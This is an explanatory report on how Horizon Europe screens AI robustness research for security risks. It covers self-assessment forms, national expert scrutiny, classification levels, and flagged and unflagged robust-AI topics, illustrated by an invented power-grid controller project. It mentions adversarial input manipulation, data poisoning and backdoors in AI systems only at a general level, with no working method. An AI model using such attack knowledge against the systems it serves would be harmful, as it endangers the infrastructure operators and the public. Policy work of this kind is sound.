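# Security checks on dual-use AI projects in EU research funding

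## How EU research grants work and what dual-use means in them

Horizon Europe is the European Union's research and innovation funding programme for 2021 to 2027. It funds projects by universities, companies, research institutes and public bodies, often in partnerships that span several countries. Applicants have to say whether their project would use or produce classified information, and whether somebody could use its results for crime or other harm. Security experts from the member states examine some proposals before the EU signs a grant. The European Commission, the EU's executive, calls the whole procedure the security appraisal. It matters to artificial intelligence because much AI safety work consists of finding out how systems break, and those findings are also useful to people who want to break them.

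### From work programme to grant

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/695 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) is the legal basis for the programme. The budget is around €95.5 billion, including €5.4 billion of post-pandemic recovery money, according to the European Commission's *HE Programme Guide* (2025). About half of the budget goes to a "pillar" for global challenges and industry, which has six thematic clusters. An AI project could fit under almost any of them, but the two most relevant here are "Digital, Industry and Space", with an indicative €13.5 billion, and "Civil Security for Society", with €1.3 billion.

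Most of the money in the clusters follows priorities that the Commission sets out in work programmes. The European Commission's *Horizon Europe Work Programme 2026-2027, 8. Climate, Energy and Mobility* (2025) runs to 339 pages for a single cluster. Each work programme contains calls for proposals, and each call contains topics, which are numbered subjects with their own conditions and budget. The topic code HORIZON-CL3-2025-01-FCT-02, for example, stands for the third cluster (civil security), the year 2025, the first call, and the second topic under "fighting crime and terrorism". CORDIS's *Open topic on prevention, detection and deterrence of various forms of crime* describes this topic as open to applicants' own ideas on new or unforeseen challenges in that field. The Commission can also mark a topic in advance as security-sensitive, which makes it a flagged topic.

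A group of organisations, called a consortium, then writes a proposal. The consortium normally needs at least three independent members from three different countries, including one EU member state. The other two can be member states or countries associated with the programme. The European Commission's *Horizon Europe Work Programme 2026-2027, 15. General Annexes* (2026) limits a standard full application to 40 pages, or 45 for research projects that receive a lump sum.

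Independent experts from outside the Commission score each proposal out of 5 on its excellence, its likely impact, and the quality of its plan for carrying out the work. A proposal needs at least 3 on each and at least 10 in total. The experts rank the proposals that meet these thresholds, and the Commission funds them in order until the topic's budget runs out. The experts assess little beyond these criteria. The European Commission's *Horizon Europe Proposal Evaluation* (2025), the standard briefing for these experts, states that they need not comment on ethics because successful proposals go through a separate ethics review. Security is also handled by other people.

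Applicants hear the result about five months after the deadline and can expect to sign the grant agreement about three months after that. Most of the security review has to fit into those three months, alongside the legal and financial checks. An invitation to prepare a grant does not commit the EU to paying.

The consortium and the funding body then sign a grant agreement, a contract that fixes the work, the budget and the deliverables. Deliverables are the reports, datasets, tools and other outputs that the project must hand over. The Commission uses them mainly to monitor progress, but after a security review, the agreement may also classify a particular deliverable or limit who can read it. The European Union's regulation defines "results" more broadly, as any tangible or intangible effect of a project, including know-how. If a researcher learns how to defeat a detection system during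 the project, that knowledge is a result even if no deliverable describes it.

Competition for these grants is heavy. The European Commission's *Annual Report on Research and Technological Development Activities of the European Union* (2026) counts 148,884 eligible proposals from 2021 to 2025, of which the programme had selected 21,329 (14%) by January 2026. More than half of the proposals (57%) scored well enough to deserve funding, but about 70% of those received none. Funding those as well would have cost another €118.5 billion. By the end of 2025 the EU had signed 19,456 grants worth €52.8 billion, averaging €2.7 million and six participants each. The digital cluster selected 1,287 of 6,947 proposals (19%) and the civil security cluster 183 of 1,533 (12%).

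Every applicant answers the security appraisal questions, but officials review only proposals that have passed the scoring threshold and are in line for funding. They probably never reviewed the security answers in most of the 127,555 proposals that the programme did not select.

### Four meanings of dual-use

People in research policy use "dual-use" to mean different things. The term has no generally accepted definition, as Bordin, Hristova and Luque-Perez (2020) note in *Horizon 2020-funded security research projects with dual-use potential*, a report for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house research service. They list four contrasts from a 2014 study by Rath and colleagues: civilian and military, peaceful and non-peaceful, legitimate and illegitimate, benevolent and malevolent. These overlap, and a single use of a technology can fall on the good side of one contrast and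 the bad side of another.

Suppose a research team writes a program that designs stickers to make a car's camera misread road signs. A carmaker can use it to test its vehicles and an army can use it to test its own trucks, so the program is dual-use in the civil and military sense. The army's tests are a military use, but a peaceful one. The use stops being peaceful if the army puts stickers along a road to strand another country's convoy. If a campaigner puts one up on a public road without permission to prove that the cars are unsafe, the use is civil and well meant but illegitimate. If someone does the same to cause a crash, the use is malevolent, even though no military is involved.

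The history of the term partly explains the confusion. Bordin and colleagues follow an account in which it first appeared in 1993, in work by the US Office of Technology Assessment, an advisory body to Congress. There it expressed the hope that civil and military research could both gain by sharing technology. In this account, the worry about unwanted uses came later, with laws against the spread of weapons. *Dual-use, quantum technologies, and responsible innovation* also dates the earliest use to 1993, but the sentence it quotes is already about weapons of mass destruction, so both meanings may well be equally old.

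Biologists have gone furthest in developing the sense of "dual-use" that concerns misuse. They use the term "dual-use research of concern", which the World Health Organization defines as life-science research that is meant to do good but that others might easily misapply to do harm. The Human Brain Project, a large EU-funded neuroscience programme, drew on this idea for its own policy, which covered political, security and intelligence uses as well as military ones. *Ethical and Social Aspects of Neurorobotics* describes that approach as broader than the Commission's policy at the time.

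### Misuse, and which rule asks about what

Dual-use describes what people could do with a technology, while misuse is something a person does with it. *Awareness of the dual-use dilemma in scientific research* (2025) defines misuse as any unethical or malicious application of research, in civilian or military settings. An army can therefore buy and use a civil navigation system, a dual-use product, without misusing it. A gang that uses a voice-cloning tool for extortion is misusing it, even though the purpose isn't military.

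EU rules draw on both ideas, and on different versions of each.

| Rule | What it asks | Idea behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Civil-only condition for funding | Do the applicants intend a civil application? | Civil and military, judged by intention |
| Export control | Can the item serve both civil and military purposes? | Civil and military, judged by capability |
| Security appraisal | Could the results serve crime or terrorism, or would the project handle classified information? | Misuse that threatens security |
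| Ethics review | Could the results harm people or their rights, for example through surveillance or profiling? | Misuse in a wider moral sense |

The first two rows are easy to confuse because both concern the distinction between civil and military use. The European Commission's *Guidance note — Research with an exclusive focus on civil applications* (2021) allows a project with a civil purpose to develop dual-use technology. Export law applies regardless of the project's purpose. The 2009 regulation that Bordin and colleagues quote, which the EU has since replaced, covered items, software and technology "which can be used for both civil and military purposes". It also covered goods that could help to make nuclear weapons, and for these the contrast is between peaceful and non-peaceful use. A project can therefore satisfy the funding rule and still need an export licence before it sends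 its software abroad.

The European Commission's *Guidance note — Potential misuse of research* (2021) divides misuse risks between two forms, the security table and the ethics table. Applicants declare a risk in the security table if criminals or terrorists could adapt the results, or if the research could lead to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They declare all other misuse risks in the ethics table. For example, a method for getting weapons past an AI baggage scanner belongs in the security table, while a tool that sorts people by ethnic origin would usually belong in the ethics table.

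The European Commission's descriptions of security scrutiny, the examination by national experts, do not quite agree. The Commission's Programme Guide of May 2025 gives its purpose as addressing potential misuse of project results. The Commission's *Horizon Europe Security Appraisal Procedure* (2025), a set of slides from a November meeting with national advisers, gives its scope as the protection of EU classified information and adds "no dual-use". The difference is partly one of wording, since "dual-use" on that slide most likely means export control, and the same slides list misuse among the aims of the wider appraisal. But a finding can help criminals without meeting the test for classification, as many findings about weak AI systems can, and the slides' narrower wording leaves it unclear how closely the experts should examine such cases.

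### Why protective AI research can be hazardous

AI robustness research is work on how AI systems fail under faults, unusual inputs or attack, and on how to prevent it. The December 2025 version of the European Commission's briefing for evaluators counts "resilience to attack and security" as part of technical robustness. Measuring this resilience requires attacking a system, so a team trying to protect one will usually end up with a set of inputs that defeat it, a program that finds more of them, and a record of which ones work best. The system's operator can use these to fix it, but they would also save an attacker months of work.

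The European Commission's misuse note gives the example of research that assesses the security systems of certain European airports to find their shortcomings. The findings could make the airports safer, but they could also, without any modification, help someone who read them plan an attack there.

How much a publication helps an attacker depends on how detailed it is. An attacker gains very little from a paper showing that image-recognition systems in general do badly in fog, but a great deal from a working script against a named product in use at a border crossing, until the operator has repaired it. Repair can be slow in AI because the weakness may lie in what the model has learned rather than in a line of code that an engineer can fix. Other models trained on similar data may share the weakness. If the team keeps the finding secret, the operators of those models remain exposed, and a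 capable attacker may discover it anyway. It is often sensible to publish the general lesson and the defence but withhold the working attack, although they cannot always be fully separated.

An applicant in this field could easily overlook the question. The misuse note lists artificial intelligence among the ethics headings, and its only passage about AI research concerns "ethics by design", the practice of building ethical principles into a system from the start. The note gives no example of an AI weakness that would help an attacker. Evaluators are unlikely to raise the question either. They assess robustness only where a topic requires it, and then they judge whether the proposed system is sound, not whether the results would be dangerous to publish.

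### What changed after Horizon 2020

Horizon 2020, which ran from 2014 to 2020, limited its security checks to proposals under flagged topics, according to Innovation Israel's *Security Scrutiny*, a guidance page for Israeli applicants. A proposal on attacks against AI systems would not have been checked if it was submitted under an unflagged computing topic.

It would still have faced some questions about misuse. Under the European Commission's *Explanatory note on potential misuse of research*, which dates from that programme, applicants who saw such a risk ticked a box in the ethics table and described their precautions, which the ethics appraisal then considered. Evaluators could also lower the mark for management if the precautions were poor. The ethics self-assessment also covered dual-use, but in the sense used in export law. Bordin and colleagues thought this made the declarations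 a poor guide to what the programme was funding, so they examined the projects themselves to find those with military potential.

Horizon Europe moved criminal and terrorist misuse from the ethics form to a security form that every applicant fills in. *Horizon Europe Security Appraisal Procedure* (Chondrogianni, 2021), a presentation by a legal officer at the Commission's home affairs department, lists the universal self-assessment among the procedure's new features. Article 20 of the Horizon Europe regulation requires a security self-assessment only "where appropriate", but the Commission made the form compulsory for all applicants. Flagged topics still exist, and they now determine which route a proposal takes through the procedure. For other proposals, the check starts with the applicant's yes or no answer, although staff at the funding body can still send a proposal for review if they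 see a problem that the applicant has denied or missed.

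## An AI robustness proposal followed through the security check

The example project is invented, but the forms and rules that apply to it are real. Five partners want to find out how AI controllers of power grids fail when somebody manipulates their inputs. A university in the Netherlands leads the consortium, which also includes a research institute in Estonia, a software company in Spain, a regional grid operator in Austria and a university in Norway. Norway is associated with Horizon Europe but is not an EU member.

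A controller of this kind reads measurements from across the grid, such as voltages and the load on each line, and decides which switches to open or how much power a battery should release. An attacker who can alter some of the readings may be able to make it disconnect a healthy line. The alterations can be so small that the operator's alarms miss them. The partners plan to look for such alterations in simulated grids first, and then on a copy of the controller that the Austrian operator uses. They promise four outputs:

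- D1, a methods paper that explains how to search for harmful alterations, with results from a simulated grid.
- D2, a benchmark dataset of normal and manipulated measurements, which other teams can use to test their own controllers.
- D3, a report on the weaknesses of the Austrian operator's controller, including which readings an attacker would have to change.
- D4, a hardened model, meaning a controller that the partners have retrained to withstand the manipulations.

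D3 is the most dangerous of these, at least until the operator fixes its system. Anyone with a copy of D4 can test attacks on it in private until one works, even though it looks purely protective. The risk from D2 depends on how closely the simulated grids resemble real ones. D1 is ordinary academic work, though it would help an attacker more if the partners published working code with it.

The consortium applies under a topic in the digital cluster that the Commission has not flagged as security-sensitive, so its proposal can go through every step of the procedure. Proposals under flagged topics go straight to the national experts.

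### Article 20

The legal basis for the procedure is Article 20 of the Horizon Europe regulation. Its German text, the European Union's *Artikel 20 VO (EU) 2021/695* (2021), has eight short paragraphs:

1. Projects must comply with EU and national security rules, above all those that protect classified information. If research outside the EU uses or produces such information, the EU must also have a security agreement with the country concerned.
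2. Proposals include a security self-assessment where appropriate.
3. The Commission or the funding body carries out a security scrutiny of proposals that raise security issues, again where appropriate.
4. Projects must follow the Commission's 2015 decision on EU classified information where it applies.
5. Participants must protect classified information, and must produce clearances from their national security authority before they start the work concerned.
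6. Outside experts who have to handle classified information need a clearance before their appointment.
7. The Commission or the funding body carries out security checks where appropriate.
8. Projects that break these rules risk rejection or termination at any time.

EU classified information (EUCI) carries one of four EU secrecy markings because its disclosure could harm the EU or a member state. Half of the article (paragraphs 1, 4, 5 and 6) concerns such information, and none of it mentions misuse. The presence of "security issues" triggers a scrutiny, but the article doesn't define that phrase. The European Commission has filled the gap through its own forms and conditions. Its General Annexes for 2026 and 2027, for instance, require a security appraisal for projects with "classified and/or sensitive information", which extends the procedure to material that carries no secrecy marking.

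### What the applicants declare

Applicants answer the security questions online, in Part A of the application. The European Commission's *Standard Application Form (HE EIC Support for Ukrainian tech SMEs and startups)* (2025) contains the full set. The form is for one call, but its questions fall under the same three headings that Chondrogianni (2021) presented for the whole programme in *Security Appraisal Procedure*. The questions, a few of them shortened or reworded, are listed below with the example project's answers.

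| Question | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| **EU classified information** | | |
| Does the project involve information or materials that need protection from unauthorised disclosure (EUCI)? | Yes | D3 may need it |
| If yes: will it use classified information as background? | No | The operator's documents are confidential, but no authority has classified them |
| Will it generate EU classified information as results? | Yes | D3 |
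| Do participants from non-EU countries need access to EUCI? | No | The Norwegian university will not work on D3 |
| If yes: do those countries have a security of information agreement with the EU? | – | Does not arise |
| **Misuse** | | |
| Does this activity have the potential for misuse of results? | Yes | D3, and possibly D2 and D4 |
| If yes: does it provide knowledge, materials and technologies that could be channelled into crime or terrorism? | Yes | An attacker could use D3 to cause a power cut |
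| Could it lead to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or ways to deliver them? | No | |
| **Other security issues** | | |
| Does this activity involve information and/or materials subject to national security restrictions? | No | The operator has checked with the Austrian authorities |
| Are there any other security issues that should be taken into consideration? | No | |

The first question is about EUCI, which a footnote on the form defines as information that already has an EU classification. Nothing in the project has one yet. Another footnote describes classified results as information that the project plans to produce and that needs protection, which fits D3 well. But applicants reach the question about results only if they answer yes to the first one, so a team that reads the first footnote literally will answer no and miss the question that fits D3. This mistake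 does little harm if the team answers yes elsewhere, because a single yes in the table starts a review.

Applicants who answer yes to any question give the page of the proposal that deals with the issue and describe their precautions in a box of up to 5,000 characters, or roughly 750 words, without disclosing secrets. Martínez-Garcia warns in *Apectos de Seguridad e información confidencial*, a 2023 presentation by Spain's contact point for the civil security cluster, that a proposal must not contain classified information. The example consortium can therefore describe the kind of test it will run on the Austrian controller, but it should leave out any weakness the operator already suspects.

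In its note on misuse, the European Commission suggests several precautions, including dummy data, staff training, security clearances and publishing only part of the results. The consortium adopts some of these. It promises that the simulated grids in D2 will not copy any real network, that only the partners who run the tests will see D3, and that nobody will release D4 until the operator has replaced its current controller.

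The partners also propose a dissemination level for each output. They would make D1 and D2 public, classify D3 at the lowest level, and mark D4 as sensitive (SEN), a label for unclassified outputs that only named groups may see. Applicants can also use the sensitive label for commercial reasons, so *Security Appraisal* (Misiak, 2026), a presentation by an official of the Commission's home affairs department (DG HOME), separates out a subcategory with stricter handling, "sensitive for security reasons".

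All this assumes that the consortium has thought about attackers. Another team with the same plans might see itself as working to improve security and answer no to every question. According to the form, incorrect information can lead to administrative sanctions, but the Commission seems very unlikely to punish researchers for an honest failure to foresee misuse.

### When applicants need the longer security section

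There is also a longer security form in Part B, the technical description of the project. Official and semi-official guidance differs on who has to complete it. Martínez-Garcia tells applicants on one slide that answering yes to any question in Part A makes the form compulsory, but the English text on another of her slides ties it to proposals under a security-sensitive topic. The European Commission's Programme Guide of May 2025 and Misiak's slides require it only under flagged topics.

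According to the European Commission's *Information on security issues (Security section)* (2022), applicants complete the security section with the proposal if it is part of their application form. Otherwise they receive it during grant preparation. The example consortium's yes answers on classified information and misuse therefore oblige it to complete only the 5,000-character box at this stage. It will need the longer section later if the national experts impose requirements. The box is called the "security self-assessment" and the longer form the "security section", which may have caused some of the confusion. Applicants who are unsure can download the Part B template for their topic to check whether it includes the section, which does not count towards the page limit.

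In the longer section, applicants summarise the security issues and explain how someone could misuse the results. They list each sensitive output with the partner responsible, the date and the organisations that may read it. If the project involves classified information, they also propose a classification level for each output, name a project security officer, and set up a security advisory board with an odd number of members and at least three.

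Under a flagged topic, the applicants give the national experts a list of outputs and readers to start from. Under an unflagged topic, the experts may have only the proposal and the short box, even if the project is just as hazardous. The example consortium would be wise to put a shorter version of the same list in the box.

### Who reviews the proposal

The table sets out the steps as the Programme Guide and the 2021 presentation describe them. Every step after the first applies only to proposals in line for funding.

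| Step | Who | When | On what basis | What they decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | Applicants | Before the deadline | Their own plans | Whether to declare an issue |
| Pre-screening | Staff of the funding body | During the scientific evaluation or soon after | The proposal and its security answers | Whether they see security issues |
| Screening | DG HOME | After the evaluation | The result of the pre-screening | Whether the proposal goes to national experts |
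| Scrutiny | National security experts, with the Commission in the chair | Before the grant agreement | The proposal, any security section and the classification guidelines | Which restrictions to recommend, or whether the project is too sensitive to fund |

HaDEA, the European Health and Digital Executive Agency, is the funding body for many topics in the digital cluster. Its staff pre-screen every proposal with at least one yes answer, and any other in which they notice a problem. They cannot close a case, because every proposal they pre-screen goes on to DG HOME. The pre-screening is close to a formality for the example project, which has declared its risks. It matters much more for a team that answered no throughout, because nobody else in the procedure is likely to pick up that proposal. The Programme Guide calls the pre-screeners "qualified staff" without specifying the qualification.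 Their ability to recognise a dangerous AI dataset that is described in reassuring terms probably varies a good deal.

At the screening stage, DG HOME decides whether national experts should look at the proposal. In the Programme Guide, the test is whether the proposal is "very likely to raise security issues for which mitigation measures should ...". Misiak's slides of March 2026 omit "very". If the change is deliberate, DG HOME has lowered the threshold, but it may just as well be an edit to shorten the slide.

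The example project should meet either version. Martínez-Garcia's list of subjects and types of result that often turn out to be sensitive includes infrastructure and utilities, digital security, and vulnerability assessments. D3 is a vulnerability assessment of a utility's digital system.

The proposal then goes to the Security Scrutiny Group. The Commission appoints the group's members in cooperation with the national security authorities and the committee of member states that oversees the relevant part of the programme. Martínez-Garcia counted 58 experts in 2023, most of them from a national security authority or a ministry such as home affairs or justice. The Commission's presentations of November 2025 and March 2026 give no newer figure. Under Horizon 2020, experts from the partners' countries examined each proposal. If the group still works this way, Dutch, Estonian, Spanish and Austrian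 experts would read the example proposal, and the Austrian would probably know the most about the grid.

The experts judge only how sensitive the information is. Chondrogianni stresses that the scrutiny is not a technical re-evaluation, so the experts cannot mark the proposal down for a weak method. Under the European Commission's Decision 2021/259, which governs classified grants, the granting authority (the funding body) makes the final decision on secrecy levels. But under the template, partners copy the levels from the experts' report into the grant agreement, which suggests that funding bodies normally follow the experts.

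The review has to fit into the roughly three months before signature. Martínez-Garcia says that it runs in parallel with the ethics review and that a flagged topic may delay signature. HaDEA warns in *Measures concerning security sensitive or classified content* that it may be unable to sign until a project has met certain conditions. If the experts ask for changes to D3, the partners could easily lose some weeks getting everybody to agree on the new text.

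### What the experts can decide

The Commission lists three outcomes: no concern, security requirements, and refusal. Security requirements cover both formal classification and limits on who may read an output, which have very different consequences for a research team.

If the experts see no concern, the grant agreement contains no security section and the partners can publish as planned. That result would be surprising here unless the consortium had dropped D3 or tested an invented controller on an invented grid.

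The partners should expect at least some limits on particular outputs. Misiak lists information on gaps and vulnerabilities in existing systems or critical infrastructure as an example of security-sensitive information, and D3 is information of this kind. Only the consortium, the Commission and outside organisations on an agreed list, such as the Austrian energy regulator, could then read it. If the partners discovered during the project that a grid operator in Slovenia uses the same controller, they would need written approval from the funding body before adding that operator to the list, although it may need the warning urgently.

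The experts can also ask for changes to the work itself. The Programme Guide mentions reducing the level of detail, using fictional scenarios and changing the scope of part of the project. For D2, the experts might ask the partners to remove any manipulation that also works on the Austrian controller. D1 would probably need no changes, provided that its examples come from simulation.

Third, D3 could become EU classified information, for which Horizon Europe projects can use three levels. RESTREINT UE/EU RESTRICTED applies when disclosure could be disadvantageous to the interests of the EU or a member state. CONFIDENTIEL UE/EU CONFIDENTIAL applies when disclosure could harm their essential interests, and SECRET UE/EU SECRET when it could seriously harm those interests. Misiak gives damage to the effectiveness or security of a state's forces as an example for the two lower levels, and threats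 to life or serious harm to public order as examples for SECRET.

None of these examples fits a regional power grid neatly. A long power cut can threaten lives, which points towards SECRET. But a report on one controller would not lead directly to a long power cut, because an attacker would still need access to the measurements and the operator could switch to manual control. Two careful experts could reasonably choose different levels.

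If D3 is classified CONFIDENTIAL or higher, the partners that handle it need security clearances for their premises and staff, and the funding body cannot sign until at least one of them has clearance for its premises. The European Commission's template allows different levels for different parts of one output, so the partners could reduce the burden by giving the general findings a lower level than the pages that identify the vulnerable readings.

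The Norwegian university could have a role in D3 after all, because the EU and Norway have had an agreement on classified information since 2004. A partner from a country without such an agreement could stay in the project, but it could not read or work on anything classified.

Finally, the experts may find the project too sensitive to fund. This can happen because the work is classified TRÈS SECRET UE/EU TOP SECRET, the fourth and highest level, which Horizon Europe cannot fund. It can also happen because the applicants lack the experience, skills or authorisations to handle classified information at the level required. The second reason is the greater risk for the example consortium, whose members know a lot about machine learning and power engineering but may know nothing about running a secure room. They would do well to find out early which of them already holds a clearance, or to be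 ready to give up D3.

A rejected consortium receives the decision, instructions on how to appeal and the reasons, though the Commission leaves out any reasons that are classified. This secrecy may be unavoidable, but it makes an appeal very hard to write, and the applicants learn little that would help them design a safer project.

If the project goes ahead, the experts' requirements become part of the grant agreement. The partners must normally add them to the text before signing, although some, such as clearances for individual staff, can follow later. The European Commission warns in its misuse note that a breach can lead to the grant being reduced or terminated.

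### Secrets or misuse

The Commission's presentations give conflicting accounts of why national experts scrutinise proposals. The November 2025 slides limit scrutiny to classified information, but in March 2026 Misiak told applicants to the civil security cluster that its purpose was to deal with potential misuse of project results, for example in crime or terrorism.

This is probably not a change of policy. In 2021, Chondrogianni had already described the purpose as preventing misuse, including the misuse of results that could damage critical infrastructure. The November slides also list limits on sensitive outputs as a possible outcome, alongside classification. The experts could hardly recommend such limits if their remit covered only classified information.

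Most likely, the experts look for any information that could help criminals or terrorists if it got out, and classification is the strongest protection they can recommend. The words "no dual-use, no restrictions" on the November slide are consistent with this if they refer to export licences and to the separate rules on which countries' organisations may take part. Article 20 allows this because it provides for scrutiny of "security issues" in general.

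The emphasis could still affect individual outputs. D3 falls within both descriptions, but D4 is less clear because a hardened controller contains no secret about any real grid. An expert who thinks mainly about classification would probably let the partners publish it. One who thinks about misuse might notice that attackers could practise on it, and recommend that only grid operators receive the full model. The applicants cannot know which kind of expert they will get. In 2023, Martínez-Garcia's list of reference documents included guidelines for the security experts, marked "coming soon". The guidelines do not appear among the guidance documents in the 2025 or 2026 slides, so if they exist, applicants may never see them.

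### Who checks ethics and export licences

The ethics review covers AI ethics. On the ethics form, applicants declare whether they will develop, deploy or use AI. Those who answer yes, as in the example project, also explain whether this could raise concerns about human rights and values, and how they will address any concerns. Qualified staff sometimes take a first look at the proposal. Ethics experts then screen it during the scientific evaluation or soon after.

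Only proposals with serious or complex issues, and those that use human embryos or embryonic stem cells, go on to a full ethics assessment. The assessment can end in clearance, clearance with conditions, or a request for more information. The earlier screening cannot impose such conditions, although it can require a project to appoint an independent ethics adviser. If a proposal fails a second assessment, the Commission rejects it.

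The example project would probably go no further than the screening, because it works with simulated grids and has no human participants. This would change if the partners built D2 from the electricity use of real households, since such data can show when people are at home. The ethics experts would then consider privacy, while the security experts considered whether the same dataset would help an attacker. Even if each group were satisfied with its own part, their advice to the partners could conflict, for instance if one wanted more documentation of the data and the other wanted less.

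Export control has no comparable review. Applicants tick a declaration that the project focuses exclusively on civil applications. In the same declaration, they promise to follow the law if the project involves dual-use items under Regulation 2021/821, the EU's export control law, and to obtain any licences before using the items. Both the 2025 form and the European Commission's *Standard Application Form (HE RI)* (2022) contain this promise. The security table has no question about export licences. The ethics table has one about exporting "any material" from the EU, but the questions around it concern things like tissue samples, animals and historical objects, so a software developer could easily overlook it.

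National authorities issue the licences and normally hear of a project only if the exporter contacts them. University staff may not realise this. DTU's *Research ethics in Horizon Europe*, a page for employees of the Technical University of Denmark, places dual-use concerns under the programme's security provisions. That is right if "dual-use" means possible misuse by criminals, but a researcher who takes it to mean export control could wrongly conclude that the security experts will deal with the licence.

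In the example project, export law becomes relevant as soon as the Dutch university wants to send its attack software to Norway. Norway is an associated country, so the Norwegian university is eligible for funding, but under export law the software is still leaving the EU. Even if the security experts have found no concern, the Dutch university has to work out whether the software is on the EU's control list or falls under one of the law's catch-all clauses, and it has to ask the Dutch authorities if it is unsure.

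## Two kinds of call for robust AI, flagged and unflagged

The example consortium's topic was unflagged, and its proposal went to the national experts because of the partners' own answers. The civil security cluster offered funding for attack-resistant AI under an unflagged topic in 2023 and a flagged one in 2026.

### How the Commission flags a topic

A topic in a work programme opens with a table of specific conditions, covering the budget, the type of project and any exceptions to the general rules. If the Commission considers the topic security-sensitive, it adds a row headed "Security Sensitive Topics". A topic without this row is unflagged.

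The text in the row hardly varies between topics. The European Commission's *Horizon Europe Work Programme 2026-2027 6. Civil Security for Society* (2025) uses it to warn applicants that some activities "may involve using classified background and/or producing security-sensitive results (EUCI and SEN)" and to refer them to the General Annexes. The Commission gives this possibility as its reason for the flag. But the same sentence appears under a topic on cryptography for digital wallets and one on attacks against AI, so applicants cannot tell from it which part of their work concerns the Commission.

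The Commission writes a work programme before anyone has written a proposal, so at that stage it can judge only the subject. Flagging a whole subject is crude, but it extends security checks to proposals whose applicants have declared no risk.

### Robust AI in 2023 and 2026

The 2023 topic, "Security of robust AI systems", had €12 million for about two projects. The European Commission wanted resilience to adversarial attacks, in which someone alters the inputs of an AI system to make it fail, and also mentioned data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the examples that a system learns from. The Commission's *Horizon Europe Work Programme 2023-2024 6. Civil Security for Society* (2022) sets no security condition for this topic but sets one for another topic in the same call, on cloud computing and connected devices. In the original text, the Commission therefore treated the AI topic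 as the less sensitive of the two, but it amended the programme later and may have added a flag before the deadline.

The 2026 topic, "SecureAI" for short, has €21.2 million for four or five projects. It again covers altered inputs and poisoned data, and it also covers backdoors (hidden faults that an attacker can trigger later) and methods for running AI on confidential data. This time the Commission included the security condition. The planned deadline was 15 September 2026, so the first projects should start in 2027.

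The type of project might explain the difference, although other cybersecurity topics do not fit this explanation. The 2023 topic funded "research and innovation actions", which mainly produce new knowledge, while SecureAI funds "innovation actions", which bring a technology closer to use. A team that tests a product already in service is more likely to find a weakness that somebody could exploit immediately. The table shows ten of the other cybersecurity topics from the two work programmes.

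| Topic | Year | Type of project | Flagged? | Topic-specific limit on who may take part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud and connected devices | 2023 | Innovation | Yes | None |
| Privacy and digital identity | 2023 | Innovation | No | None |
| **Security of robust AI systems** | 2023 | Research | No | None |
| Software and hardware security | 2024 | Innovation | No | None |
| Move to post-quantum cryptography | 2024 | Research | No | EU, associated and OECD countries |
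| Software and hardware security | 2026 | Research | Yes | EU and associated countries, no outside control |
| **SecureAI** | 2026 | Innovation | Yes | EU and associated countries, no outside control |
| Advanced cryptography | 2026 | Research | Yes | EU and associated countries, no outside control |
| AI for cybersecurity | 2027 | Research | Yes | EU and associated countries, no outside control |
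| Cloud and connected devices | 2027 | Innovation | Yes | EU and associated countries, no outside control |

The 2024 and 2026 topics on software and hardware security have the same full title. The 2024 topic funded innovation actions and had no flag, even though it called for automated ways of discovering vulnerabilities, which attackers can use as readily as defenders. The 2026 topic funds research actions and has a flag. Innovation actions are closer to the market than research actions, so if closeness to the market decided which topics were flagged, the 2024 topic would have the flag instead.

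### Does the flag follow the hazard or the budget line?

A proposal's route arguably depends more on the budget line that pays for it than on the danger of its results. The Commission flagged all five of the 2026 and 2027 topics in the table, although they include work with very different risks. Even within SecureAI, a team that develops ways to keep hospital data private during training faces the same scrutiny as one that builds attacks on AI in power stations.

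The earlier programme fits the argument less well. In 2023 and 2024, the Commission flagged only one of the five cybersecurity topics, so it was not flagging the whole budget line. The flagged topic asked for tools to protect critical infrastructure, and a 2024 topic in a different part of the cluster, on real-time data analysis for infrastructure networks, was also flagged. The Commission may therefore have been considering what an attacker could damage, which is a reasonable measure of hazard. By that measure it could easily have flagged the robust AI topic too, because AI already helps to run much of this infrastructure. However, the topic's text mentions only "AI systems" in general.

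The year of a call is now a better predictor of the flag than the danger of the work. Greater alarm may explain the change between the two programmes. The introduction to the 2022 text mentions lessons from the COVID-19 pandemic, while the one from 2025 opens with hybrid threats and Russia's war against Ukraine. The Commission also planned to hand the 2026 and 2027 cybersecurity calls to the European Cybersecurity Competence Centre, an EU body in Bucharest, and it may have found it simpler to give every topic the same security conditions.

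Flagging everything in cybersecurity adds little to the national experts' workload, because the calls are small. The Commission expects to fund 11 to 14 projects from the 2026 cybersecurity call and 15 to 19 from the 2027 call. Even with some reserve proposals, the experts would probably have fewer than 50 to read over two years.

Applicants bear more of the burden, since all must complete the longer security section and most will not be funded. The civil security cluster received 1,022 eligible proposals from 2021 to 2024 and selected 136, or 13%, according to the European Commission's annual report on 2024. Its cybersecurity calls are more competitive. NCC-DE's *Report on Publication of Statistics on Closed Calls for Proposals*, from Germany's national cybersecurity coordination centre, counts 531 proposals in the same four years. Of these, 357 were good enough to fund, but only 54 were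 funded. The success rate fell from 14.3% in 2021 to 8.0% in 2024.

These two sets of figures differ slightly because the Commission counted in January 2025 and included only calls it had fully evaluated. The cybersecurity call that closed in November 2024 is probably missing from the cluster's total.

The 2024 topic on software and hardware security attracted 102 proposals, of which six received funding. If the Commission had flagged it, the 96 unsuccessful consortia would each have written a security section that no security expert had reason to read, though they could have reused the text in later applications.

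### What the public can see of the funded projects

CORDIS, the EU's public database of research projects, includes at least three projects from the 2023 topic on robust AI.

- CoEvolution is building a hub for assessing the risks and security of AI models. The University of Cagliari, one of the partners, gives its budget as almost €6 million.
- cPAID is developing a cloud-based system to defend AI applications against attack. Another partner, in VUB's *Cloud-based, Platform-agnostic adversarial AI Defence framework*, puts its budget at about €5.5 million.
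- GuardAI works on AI that runs on the device itself, for example in drones, self-driving vehicles and network equipment. The CORDIS description of the project states that such systems are open to adversarial attacks when they make decisions in real time.

SecureAI has no projects to compare with these yet, so the sample cannot show whether flagged projects restrict more of their results. Consortia in the sample treat their outputs differently even under the same unflagged topic.

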